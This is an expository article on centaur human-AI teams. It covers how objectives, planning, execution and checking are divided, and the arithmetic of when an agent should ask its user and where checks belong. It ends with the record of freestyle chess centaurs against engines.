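# Centaur human-AI teams: who decides what, when the person is asked, and what happens when the person's aim is bad

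## What a centaur system is and how it divides the work

A centaur system is a team in which a person sets the objective and directs the work, while an AI carries out a large share of it. The objective is the result the person asks for, including any later revisions. For example, a manager might ask an AI agent (a program that can search the web, run code and write documents on its own) for a market report, strike a step from its plan, and later send it back to look at a competitor it missed. The word "centaur" comes from a form of chess in which players consulted computers during the game, and it is now also used in military planning and management. The appeal of these teams is complementarity, which means that the person and the AI are each right in some cases where the other is wrong, so together they might avoid errors that either would make alone.

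### Neighbouring arrangements

In full automation, the AI works from the initial instruction to the result without further human input. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe this as the highest of five levels. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot redirect the work. A person still writes the request, and the AI pursues whatever that person asked for.

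An AI that only advises does much less than one in a centaur system. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) defines advising, following the psychology of human teams, as giving expert support without authority over the person who receives it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale with a "consultant" level, at which the AI plays a substantive role but only when a person invokes it. A radiologist who asks a model for a second opinion and then writes the report herself is using the model as an adviser. If the model drafted the report and she decided what to send back for another look, she would be working in a centaur system.

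Two more labels, "cyborg" and "self-automator", come from a study of management consultants. The cyborg works with the AI at every step. For example, she might write half a paragraph, have the model finish it, rewrite the ending, and then ask the model to criticize the argument. The centaur hands over whole pieces of work and takes them back at chosen points, so it stays fairly clear who did what. The self-automator hands over the task and accepts what comes back. This has the same effect on the result as full automation, even if the software offered an editable plan and a pause button that the person didn't use.

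In a "reverse centaur" the person serves the machine. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow gives the example of a freelancer behind a summer reading guide, published by Hearst in 2025, that listed books a chatbot had made up. The freelancer was practically the sole author of a 64-page insert, which Doctorow estimates was work for dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. Doctorow argues that his real job was to check an AI's output on a schedule too tight to do it properly, and to take the blame. Doctorow contrasts this with his own use of a transcription model, which he ran on 30 hours of audio to find a quotation he half remembered, then checked the passage by ear. In both cases software did most of the work and a person was responsible for checking the result. The difference was who chose the tool, the pace and the amount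 of checking, so a human check alone does not distinguish a centaur from a reverse centaur.

*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (Jadad, 2026) sorts arrangements by who frames the problem, who redirects the work and who answers for the result. In the "Centaur" position, a human frames the problem, directs the work and keeps final authority. In the "Minotaur" position, the AI drives the work, and people supervise, handle exceptions or have a formal power to override it. In one example, a hospital's AI sets the default order of patients, and clinicians can overrule it only within limits. The paper is conceptual and has no data, but it plausibly argues that an organisation can slide from Centaur to Minotaur as the system gets more capable and people challenge it less, even if all job titles and sign-offs stay the same.

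Management writers such as Jadad use "centaur" for human-led work. Saghafian and Idan (2024), in *Effective Generative AI*, use it for a model that builds human intuition into its own learning. In their general scheme, one model learns from ordinary data, another learns from records of human preferences, opinions or decisions, and a combined model draws on both, with limits on how much the human data can change the result. They call this a merge and distinguish it from "human-in-the-loop" methods, in which person and algorithm remain separate. In work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients, such a model outperformed the algorithm alone, which outperformed the medical experts. This is evidence about how to train a model, but it doesn't show whether a person should direct one. The language model named Centaur, built to predict how people behave in psychology experiments, is unrelated to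 centaur systems.

"Human-AI team" is hardly a safer label. Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers on such teams into five distinct types, and doubted that findings from one type apply to another. In one paper, a person and an AI admitted staff to a restricted building by facial recognition. In another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs from the air. Comparing results across such different settings requires knowing who did which part of the work.

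### Four jobs

Any project contains four jobs: setting the objective, planning, execution and checking. In 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate, while computers did the routine work that prepares for decisions (summarised in Tong, 2026, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*). This split gives people the objective and the checking, and gives machines much of the execution. Present agents also draft the plan.

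| Arrangement | Objective | Planning | Execution | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that only advises | Person | Person | Person, with AI suggestions on request | Person |
| Cyborg | Person | Person and AI together | Person and AI, interleaved | Person, continuously |
| Centaur system | Person | AI drafts, person amends | Mostly AI | Person, at chosen points and at the end |
| Self-automator | Person | AI | AI | Little or none |
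| Full automation | Person, once, at the start | AI | AI | AI |
| Reverse centaur | Employer | Employer or AI | Mostly AI, at the machine's pace | Person, without the time to do it well |

In every row a human being sets the objective. The other three jobs vary, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang show how freely a designer can reassign them. They keep the model, the tools and the request (to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) constant and change only the user's role. An "operator" plans everything, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports. A "collaborator" leaves the reading to the agent but handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. A "consultant" comments on a plan that the agent writes and carries out, and can pause the agent but cannot take over the controls. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it needs a password or a signature,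 and never contacts an "observer". The agent is equally capable in all five cases, so its developers choose how autonomous it is. Centaur systems sit mainly at the collaborator and consultant levels, and they approach full automation as the approver's signature becomes a formality.

The roles can also change during a task. In *ResearStudio*, Yang and Weng (2025) built a research agent whose user can pause it, edit its plan or code, run some commands herself and then let it resume.

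### A market report from instruction to delivery

Suppose a firm that makes bicycle lights is thinking of selling in Germany, and a manager asks an agent for a report on the German market. After that first message, her influence on the work depends on its decision points, the places where the system stops, or where she can stop it, so that she can choose how the work continues. A redirection is an instruction she gives during the work that changes what the AI does next. Deferral is when the AI passes a case or a choice to her instead of deciding it.

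The agent first asks about what the request left open, such as whether she wants retail or wholesale sales and for which years. Her one-sentence answer shapes all the research that follows. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the help page for a commercial agent of this kind, lists such clarifying questions as something the user may see before the research starts.

The agent then proposes a plan: collect sales figures, list competitors, estimate demand, write. The manager adds a step on German approval rules for bicycle lights, because she knows of another exporter who ran into them. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give two reasons for this that apply here. A run can last from minutes to hours, so a misunderstanding takes much less time to fix beforehand.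 The user may also know something about the method that the agent doesn't, even when the request is clear. In their example, the agent would look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one.

The research then runs, and either the manager or the agent can interrupt it. The manager may notice that the agent has spent a long time on patents and tell it to move on. ChatGPT's users can interrupt to refine the focus or change which sources the agent may use. Users seem to want this control. In the small study behind *InterDeepResearch* (2026), all participants wanted to steer the research as it ran, and one wanted to move the agent from details to a broader search, or have it go deeper once a good lead turned up. The agent may also stop because two sources give market sizes that differ by half. Designers have not settled how readily it should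 do so. Magentic-UI's lead agent is instructed to try everything else before asking the user for help. Mozannar and colleagues say they arrived at this wording through informal use because they had no data on when an interruption is right.

Suppose the manager settles the conflict by telling the agent to drop a consultancy's estimate and use the trade association's figures. According to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's technical report on its own agent, a message about evidence, priorities or method leaves the task the same. The system should keep finished work that the change does not affect, discard whatever depended on the dropped input, and revise the remaining steps. Here, it would keep the section on approval rules and discard the demand forecast built on the consultancy's estimate. If the manager instead writes that the firm has ruled out Germany and needs a list of Polish distributors,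 she has changed the requested result. The developers treat this as a new task, although the system may reuse files that are still valid.

Some decision points concern a single action the agent proposes, such as buying a dataset or uploading the firm's own sales figures to an online forecasting tool. Magentic-UI marks each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. It always requires the user's approval to upload a file, but never to scroll a page. Clicking a button may be irreversible, so a separate language model judges whether to ask the user first.

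Another choice before the writing begins is whether the report should lead with the size of the market or the obstacles to entering it. The manager then receives a document with citations and has to check it. This is also a decision point, because she can accept the report, ask about it or send it back.

Decision points can be much less frequent than this. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) records every human intervention in a research programme where the agent chose the hypotheses, wrote the code and interpreted the results. When progress levelled off, the researchers amended the agent's brief to favour structural innovation over tuning settings, and left it to work out what that meant.

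### Augmentation and synergy

Whether this stopping and steering is worthwhile depends on what one compares the team with. Let *H*, *A* and *T* be the quality of work done by the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, *T* > *H*. Synergy means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, *T* > max(*H*, *A*).

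Suppose independent readers would score the manager's unaided report 55 out of 100, the agent's 75, and their joint report 70. The manager gains 15 points from working with the AI, but the firm would get a better report if she left the work to the agent after the first instruction. Augmentation doesn't capture this because it compares the team with the person working alone, which is no longer the firm's alternative once it has the agent. If the joint report scored 80, there would be synergy, and the firm would have a reason to keep her involved, provided the extra five points were worth her time.

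If the person is better than the AI, the two tests coincide, because max(*H*, *A*) is then simply *H*. They come apart only when the AI is the stronger partner, so the choice of test matters more as AI improves. The example is not far-fetched either. Tong's review, relying on meta-analytic evidence, reports that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, and to show a gain in creating content and formulating problems. (Tong himself uses "augmentation" for something else, the tradition of treating computers as tools that strengthen the human intellect.)

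Some reasons to keep a person involved do not depend on synergy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang mention users who want to learn the skill. Jadad mentions decisions where part of the purpose is for a person to be visibly responsible, as when a chief executive faces workers whose plant is to close. These are good reasons, but they are not evidence that the work comes out better.

### Pursuing an objective well and having a good one

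Each of these scores measures success against a given objective without assessing the objective itself. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example. It shortened 100 detailed research requests and paired each with a report representing what the user had in mind. A language model with private access to that report played the user. Agents could ask it questions while planning, researching and writing, and were scored on how closely the finished report resembled the paired one. Interaction raised the average score of each of the seven models tested, by 6.39 points overall, but lowered the score in 19.9% of individual cases. The score is a fair measure of how well an agent finds out what someone wants and delivers it, but it would work the same way if what the user wanted were foolish or cruel.

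A team can therefore fail by pursuing its objective badly or by having a bad objective, and these are separate problems. In Prospect's *Why artificial intelligence is no substitute for real learning* (2026), a university teacher describes a student who used AI to produce, over a weekend, preliminary results that were not expected for another three months. The two spent many hours trying to interpret the results before they looked at the raw data and found that the AI had produced garbage and then summarised it in handsome graphs. The project's aim was sound but its execution failed, so the remedy was better checking, and they added a test at each stage of the work.

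Suppose the manager has already made up her mind about Germany and wants a report that will persuade the board. She tells the agent what to emphasise when it asks. She deletes the step on approval rules from the plan, has the agent drop the more pessimistic of two forecasts, and cuts a remaining caveat on her last reading. Every decision point has worked as its designers intended, but the board is worse informed than it would have been with a less skilled team. The manager may sincerely believe that the firm lacks customers when in fact it cannot fill the orders it has, in which case an excellent report on Germany helps make its problem worse.

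The questions at these decision points are about what she wants. An approval check on a risky action comes closest to asking whether she should want it, but it covers only one action at a time, and nothing she did to the report would have triggered it. An agent might refuse or object, but that is a separate mechanism from asking for direction. Automating the work fully would not solve the problem, because the agent would still start from her instruction.

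## Theory: when a person adds accuracy and when asking is worth the cost

We assume for now that the objective is sound. To improve the result, a person must be right in some cases where the AI is wrong, and someone must be able to tell which cases those are. Answering also takes her time, so even a helpful answer may not be worth asking for.

### A ceiling for teams that pick between two answers

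Let the person and the AI answer the same questions separately, and let the team adopt one of the two answers each time. In some cases both are right, in some only the AI is, in some only the person is, and in the rest both are wrong. Call the first three shares *B* (both), *M* (only the machine) and *P* (only the person). The AI's accuracy is then *A* = *B* + *M*, and the person's is *H* = *B* + *P*. Where both are wrong, the team has no right answer to choose. If it chose perfectly everywhere else, its accuracy would be

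*B* + *M* + *P* = *A* + *P*.

The ceiling is therefore the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right. A team can gain at most the smaller of *P* and *M* over its better member. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. The AI was right on 65.3% of cases and only people were right on another 12.7%, so the ceiling was 78.0%. However, the selection methods tested in the paper averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

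How much accuracy a person can add to an AI depends on how little their errors overlap. Suppose an AI gets 800 of 1,000 cases right. One colleague gets 780 right, but only 20 of those are among the AI's 200 errors, so together they could get at most 820 right. Another colleague gets just 600 right, but these include 120 of the AI's errors, so he and the AI could get up to 920 right. The weaker colleague is potentially the better partner, though the team would have to know to ignore him on the 320 cases where he is wrong and the AI is right.

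The room for improvement also shrinks as the AI gets better, because *P* cannot exceed the AI's error rate. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a person can add at most two percentage points of accuracy, though those two points may still matter a lot if the remaining errors are serious.

The ceiling applies to teams that send each case to either the person or the AI, but not to teams that combine their answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a team may average two predictions, or settle on a category that neither member first proposed. Suppose the manager from the bicycle-light firm puts the German market at €60 million, the agent puts it at €100 million and the truth is €80 million. Choosing either figure leaves an error of €20 million, while averaging them leaves none. Discussion can also improve on both first estimates, for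 example when her objection leads the agent to a source that neither had in mind. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to a long report that they shape together.

### Knowing which cases to hand over

Real teams fall short of the ceiling because they don't know which cases belong to *P*. Suppose the same AI, which is right on 800 of 1,000 cases, flags the 200 where its confidence is lowest. On its own, it would get 100 of these right, along with 700 of the other 800. If a person decides the flagged cases instead and gets 120 right, the team gets 700 + 120 = 820 right. If she gets 90 right, the team gets 790, and the firm would do better to use the AI alone.

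Handing over a share *f* of the cases changes the team's accuracy by *f* times the difference between the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy on those cases. Here that is 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.50), or two points. Her accuracy on the other cases has no effect. A person who would get 850 of all 1,000 cases right is better than the AI overall, but if she gets only 90 of the flagged ones right, the team gets 790 right, fewer than either would alone.

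Even the successful team wastes much of what she knows. Suppose her 120 right answers consist of 70 cases that the AI would have got wrong and 50 that it would have got right. She has then corrected 70 of the AI's errors and introduced 50 new ones. Someone who could tell which answer to trust in each case would have kept the 70 corrections and avoided the 50 new errors, for a score of 870. She also never saw the 800 cases that the AI did not flag, 100 of which it got wrong.

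Improving the flag would raise the team's accuracy more than improving the person. If the AI flagged exactly its 200 errors and she still got 60% of them right, the team would get 920 cases right. She probably wouldn't manage 60%, since cases that defeat the AI are often hard for people as well. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that combining people and AI with a confidence-based rule scored only 69.3%, against 68.9% for the AI alone, although in another 8.9% of cases the people were right and the AI was wrong.

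### A rule for asking

Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right on the case at hand, *h* the chance that the person would be, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of asking. If the AI decides, the expected loss is (1 − *a*) × *L*. If it asks, the expected loss is (1 − *h*) × *L* + *c*. Asking is better when

(*h* − *a*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the agent has to choose between two definitions of the market. It would choose correctly 70% of the time and the manager 95%. A wrong choice costs €2,000 in rework, and interrupting her costs €30. Asking her saves an expected 0.25 × €2,000, or €500, so the agent should ask. It may be right only half the time about the colour scheme of the charts, but if an error costs €20 to fix, asking saves an expected €9 and costs €30. The agent should pick a colour without asking, even though it is less certain about the colour than about the market.

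High stakes alone are not a reason to let the person decide. If the agent reads the German approval rules correctly 90% of the time and the manager, who doesn't know German, would be right 80% of the time, asking her to decide makes an error more likely. The higher the stakes, the more harm that does. The firm may need to ask a lawyer instead.

The rule also shows that a gain in accuracy can lose money. When the person raised the team's score from 800 to 820 correct answers, she answered 200 questions to prevent a net 20 errors. At €5 a question and €40 an error, the firm paid €1,000 to save €800.

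These calculations assume that someone knows *a* and *h* for the particular case, but the AI's estimate of its own accuracy may be wrong, and records of the person's accuracy seldom exist. They also assume that all errors are equally bad, so a missed hazard is no worse than a false alarm. The person's answer is assumed to be final, and her tenth answer of the afternoon as careful as her first. The cost *c* is assumed to include any waiting, and answering this question doesn't delay her work on others. The last assumption is that each decision has no effect on later ones.

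Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove a version of the rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. When all errors are equally bad and asking has no cost, the best policy hands over a case exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the AI's best answer. They add that the analysis easily extends to include a cost of asking. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) writes the cost of deferral as one constant multiplied by the expert's error, plus a second constant, which correspond to *L* and *c* here. An older approach, which Mozannar and Sontag trace to work by Chow in 1970, gives every refusal to answer the same fixed cost. In the rule above, this amounts to treating the person as always right (*h* = 1). The AI should then ask whenever its confidence falls below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 98.5% for the question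 about market definitions.

### Questions about what the person wants

Many questions in a project are about what the person wants. She is the authority on that, so comparing her accuracy with the AI's is less natural. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general rule from decision theory. The agent calculates the expected value of acting now on its best guess and the expected value of acting after hearing the answer, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. The difference is the value of the question, and the agent should ask only if that value exceeds the cost of asking.

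Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that the manager wants to sell through shops and 40% likely that she wants to sell to wholesalers. A report on the right channel is worth 100 to her, and a report on the wrong one is worth 20. Guessing shops has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, while asking first guarantees 100, so the question is worth 32. If the agent could instead write a report covering both channels, worth 90 to her either way, the question would be worth only 10. And if every possible answer would lead to the same report, the question would be worth nothing, however uncertain the agent was.

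Ask2Decide, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), sets each task as an optimisation problem so that the value of asking can be calculated exactly. A solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and the benchmark includes control facts that do not change the plan. Outside such problems, the agent has to estimate the value of asking. Dong and colleagues had the language model output its own probabilities and simulate the user's replies. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tasks from guessing animals to booking flights. A model that is badly wrong about what the user probably wants will still miscalculate the value of asking. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

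Deciding whether asking is worthwhile is harder when several agents share one person. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records for a missing fact, work on other parts of the task, or ask. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a specification is in the records, and that one search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two, so each failed search strengthens the case for asking. Their model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for the time she spends answering, and for delay.

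They show that an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works, so two equally uncertain agents should sometimes behave differently. They also prove that no ranking computed for each agent separately can always pick the right question for the person to answer first, since the other agents have to wait during each answer. In simulations, their policy for coordinating the agents cut costs by 18% to 31% on average against three common rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, which leaves out the problem that lowered the team to 790.

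### One check in twenty steps

In a long project, a mistake at one step can spoil the steps that build on it. Suppose a project has twenty steps, the AI gets each right 97% of the time independently of the others, and any unrepaired error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Now suppose the manager checks the work after step 10 and repairs 80% of the projects that have gone wrong by then. The AI gets the first ten steps right in 73.7% of projects, and she repairs 80% of the other 26.3%, so 94.7% enter the second half without errors. The AI has a 73.7% chance of getting the last ten steps right, so the overall chance of success rises to about 70%.

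This assumes that a repair is complete and that she never damages sound work. Under the same assumptions, a check that repairs a share *r* of spoiled projects gives a success rate of

(1 − *r*) × (chance that all twenty steps succeed) + *r* × (chance that every step after the check succeeds).

With *r* at 80%, the project succeeds 62% of the time if the check comes after step 5, 70% after step 10, 80% after step 15 and 91% after step 20. So if repair is equally easy at any time, a single check should come at the end, where it covers all the work. The reason to check earlier is that repair gets harder. By the end, the agent may have sent the emails and spent the budget, or the board may be meeting in an hour. If a final check can rescue only 30% of spoiled projects, success falls to 68%, slightly below the 70% from a check after step 10. If it can find faults but repair none, success stays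 at 54%, though the firm at least knows not to use a faulty report.

More checks do not make up for weak ones. If checks after steps 5, 10 and 15 each repair 20% of the projects spoiled by that point, 65% of projects succeed, fewer than with the single midpoint check that repairs 80%.

An experiment with automated checks is consistent with this. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed 346 false statements through a chain of AI agents that wrote reports. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors survived to the end. With a check after the last agent, which could detect errors but not correct them, 58.4% survived. With the same checks after every handoff and corrections passed to the next agent, 16.2% survived. The paper attributes the difference to placement alone, but the ability to correct errors also changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The reports with the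 fewest errors also got the lowest score for overall quality, 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.16 with no checks.

*Sherlock* (2025) allocates a limited number of automated checks. It always checks the last step, then uses the remaining checks on the first steps, followed by the steps where the most branches of the work come together. This makes sense given the arithmetic above, because a final check covers everything and a check near the start stops an error before it spreads.

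The timing of checks also affects how long the work takes. Suppose the agent goes wrong at step 3 of 20. If the manager finds out at the end, the agent has to redo eighteen steps, but if she finds out after step 10, it redoes eight. Checking every step would reduce this to one but interrupt her twenty times. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model of this trade-off after watching eight people supervise agents. The people tended to confirm the result, look for the error, correct it and have the agent redo what followed. The model spaces the checks to minimise the expected total time, and in a test with 48 participants it cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end. Designers could also reduce how much has to be redone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) proposes letting users return to a finished step, change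 it and continue from there.

Instructions about the goal, by contrast, lose value as the work proceeds. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from agents' instructions and supplied it later at fixed points. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents given the goal from the start succeeded at least once in three tries 80% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never got it. The rate was 78% when the goal was supplied a tenth of the way through, 44% at halfway, and 39% at 70% of the way, which was no better than never supplying it. Information about which data to use kept some value until about halfway, but supplying it near the end lowered success to 25%, compared with 33% for agents that never received it.

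Gulati and colleagues' explanation is that a clarification can help only to the extent that the agent has not yet acted on a wrong assumption. Their summary that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none goes too far, because on coding tasks a missing constraint supplied 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of their groups were small, but the results support asking about the goal at the start and checking the work later, while there is still time to repair it. The late-2025 models they tested did neither reliably on their own. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

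### What should trigger a question

A system can't observe *h* and *a* directly, and it usually doesn't detect its own mistakes. It needs a trigger, some event it can recognise as a reason to stop.

The simplest trigger is a fixed stage, such as approval of the plan or a midpoint review. It doesn't depend on the AI knowing when it might be wrong, so it can expose an error even when the AI is entirely confident. But the designer sets the stages before anyone knows where the trouble will be, so some questions are pointless and some errors fall between checks. The manager may also start approving out of habit. If the last thirty plans were fine, she may accept the next one without reading it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes this as a general conundrum of automation: the more reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able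 to take over. In the twenty-step project, if the manager reads only one midpoint report in four, her repair rate drops from 80% to 20% and success from 70% to 58%, though the firm's records would still show a human check on every project.

Showing her the cases where the AI has low confidence directs her attention better, provided the AI is wrong more often when it is less confident. This can never catch confident errors, such as the 100 wrong answers among the 800 unflagged cases. An AI that claims 80% confidence on every case and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which cases to hand over. Shi and colleagues measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet model and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. Low confidence may also pick out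 cases that nobody can answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI's average confidence was 0.65 where only people were right and 0.52 where both people and the AI were wrong, so the least confident cases were not the ones where people helped most.

Learned deferral is an attempt to solve this by training the system on the person's record as well as its own. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a model that is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. A rule based on the model's confidence would pass these cases to the doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them and the model should decide. Their training method therefore minimises the sum of the model's losses on the cases it keeps and the doctor's losses on the cases it passes on. They prove that this reduces to the older confidence rule when the doctor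 does equally well on every case. The method can also pass on fewer cases from a group the doctor is biased against.

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferring to an expert as one more answer that the classifier can give, and train the classifier and the deferral rule together. To show why joint training helps, they consider a population of two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier is too simple to fit both. A classifier trained alone compromises between the groups and does badly on each, while one trained with the deferral rule leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one well.

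Learned deferral is hard to use when data is scarce, because it needs many similar past cases with both the person's answer and the correct one. A hospital may have this data for chest X-rays, but a firm entering Germany for the first time does not. The data also goes out of date when the person tires, improves or leaves. The method also assumes that the system's choice of who decides is final, but in a centaur system the person can ignore what the AI tells her.

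*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who follows the AI on cases where she is unsure, but less often the more it contradicts her on cases where she is confident. Suppose she is right half the time when unsure. One AI is right on 70% of those cases and contradicts her on 10% of the cases where she is confident. She follows it nine times in ten when unsure, and her accuracy on those cases is 68%. A more specialised AI is right on 80% of them but contradicts her on 40% of her confident cases. She then follows it only six times in ten, and her accuracy is again 68%. The exact link between contradiction and trust is an assumption, but the example shows how an AI built to cover her weaknesses can lose its advantage because she follows it less often.

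Another trigger is an action that is hard or impossible to undo, such as the file uploads for which Magentic-UI always requires approval. The rule for asking supports asking here when *L* is large, as long as the person is more likely than the AI to judge the action correctly. The trigger misses damage that builds up through harmless-looking steps. Choosing the wrong consultancy's estimate is easy to reverse at the time, and so is each calculation that uses it, but the forecast is worthless by the end. If the list of risky actions is too long, she again starts approving requests out of habit, and approves the dangerous upload along with the twenty routine ones before it.

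The software needs only a pause button for the person to interrupt the agent. Interrupting lets her use knowledge that the agent has no reason to suspect she has, such as the other exporter's trouble with approval rules. (The off-switch game formalises the separate question of whether an AI would have reason to let her stop it.) But she has to be watching. Six of the eight people in the preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues said that being able to take control left them unsure when to check. People delegate work so that they can do something else, and the National Academies note that they are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous. The same review reports limited evidence that letting operators decide when to change the level of automation has generally worked better than letting the system decide, but it adds that operators can become too busy to make the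 change. At such times the system has to stop and ask without waiting for her to notice.

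## The record from chess

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working as teams, and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. A centaur shows synergy only if it does better than a strong engine (a chess-playing program) alone, but much of the record consists of other comparisons.

### Advanced and freestyle chess

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In 1998 he introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game but chooses the moves himself. He played the first match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, that June. Each player had an hour per game, and they consulted an engine in four games and a database of past games in the other two. The match ended 3–3. Both men had the same help, so the result doesn't show whether either of them would have beaten the engine alone.

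Freestyle chess, which began in 2004, allowed teams, any number of engines and any hardware, and entrants could let an engine play by itself. Between 2005 and 2008, a sponsor in Abu Dhabi backed eight tournaments with $132,000 in prizes. Two American amateurs using several engines won the first, against a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Kasparov's explanation, quoted in part by the website *ai chess*, was that a weak player with a machine and a good process had beaten strong players with machines and an inferior process.

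One win is weak evidence for a general rule, but there is some better evidence. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, cite a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that compared people's results in ordinary tournaments with their results as centaurs and found no correspondence. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who has organised many freestyle events, recalls in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) that chess masters did not do well in the early years because they were somewhat computer-illiterate. So skill at running the engines seems to have mattered more than skill at chess.

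Shoresh and Loewenstein say that a centaur consistently took first place in the eight tournaments, but lists of the winners identify the second champion as the chess supercomputer Hydra, playing under a nickname. First places are also weak evidence that centaurs were better than engines, because a centaur will usually win when most entrants are centaurs, even without any advantage.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, compared the quality of the moves instead. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse 850 freestyle performances from those years and about as many by engines alone. Even in these years, the centaurs' advantage depended on the measure. Freestyle players had 85 of the top 100 performances when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly less than half of the top places when ranked by average error per move.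 Many of the best engine performances came from test matches with more thinking time than the freestyle games, which may have helped the engines.

### What the person did during a game

Engines did the calculating. According to Nickel, the person decided how long to spend on a move, which lines the engines should search more deeply, and what to do when engines disagreed or rated several moves as equal. The person could also apply what they knew about types of position.

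A game from the 2014 tournament shows how much the choice of line could matter. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had to choose between a rook move and a queen check. Several engines rated both as roughly a draw. He trusted them and played the rook move, which led to an equal ending. The check would have won, because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, the engine Houdini took 80 minutes to prefer the check, and Stockfish took three minutes. But when someone entered the check and the obvious moves after it by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

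Günes spent three and a half minutes on the move, so he would have had time to confirm a hunch about the check. His opponent did notice the check, because he saw another engine, Komodo, analysing it. A person could have improved on the engines' first answer here, but Günes accepted it.

Involving a person also had disadvantages. Centaurs lost time operating the software and sometimes entered the wrong move. An engine playing alone could calculate without interruption, including while its opponent was thinking.

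### Centaurs against engines playing alone

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 allows a direct comparison of centaurs and engines. Thirty invited players each played one another once, with 90 minutes per player per game plus 15 seconds a move. Before every round, each player chose whether to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. Nickel reported the results of games between centaurs and engines after 18 of the 29 rounds.

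| Engine playing alone | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 |

With a draw worth half a point, the centaurs scored 53.5 points to their opponents' 42.5, or 56% of the total. They played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal colours they would have scored about 54%. The lead could also be partly luck. If the two sides were equally strong, the 37 decisive games would still split at least this unevenly about one time in ten.

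The centaurs' lead also doesn't measure only what the person added during play. Entrants usually had two computers for analysis, and a centaur could compare several engines where an automatic player relied on one. Cryptic, a private engine on very powerful hardware, matched the centaurs. Preparation between rounds mattered too. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, who finished second, saw another centaur beat an automatic player's French Defence and prepared for the same opening. In the thread *Centaur vs Unassisted Engine*, a player reports winning many drawn endings by playing on against engines that lacked tablebases, databases of solved endings. The engines' owners could have fixed this weakness by installing a file.

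A centaur team, the English player Anson Williams and his helpers, won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess (*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*). But about 83% of the field played as centaurs, so a centaur was likely to win anyway.

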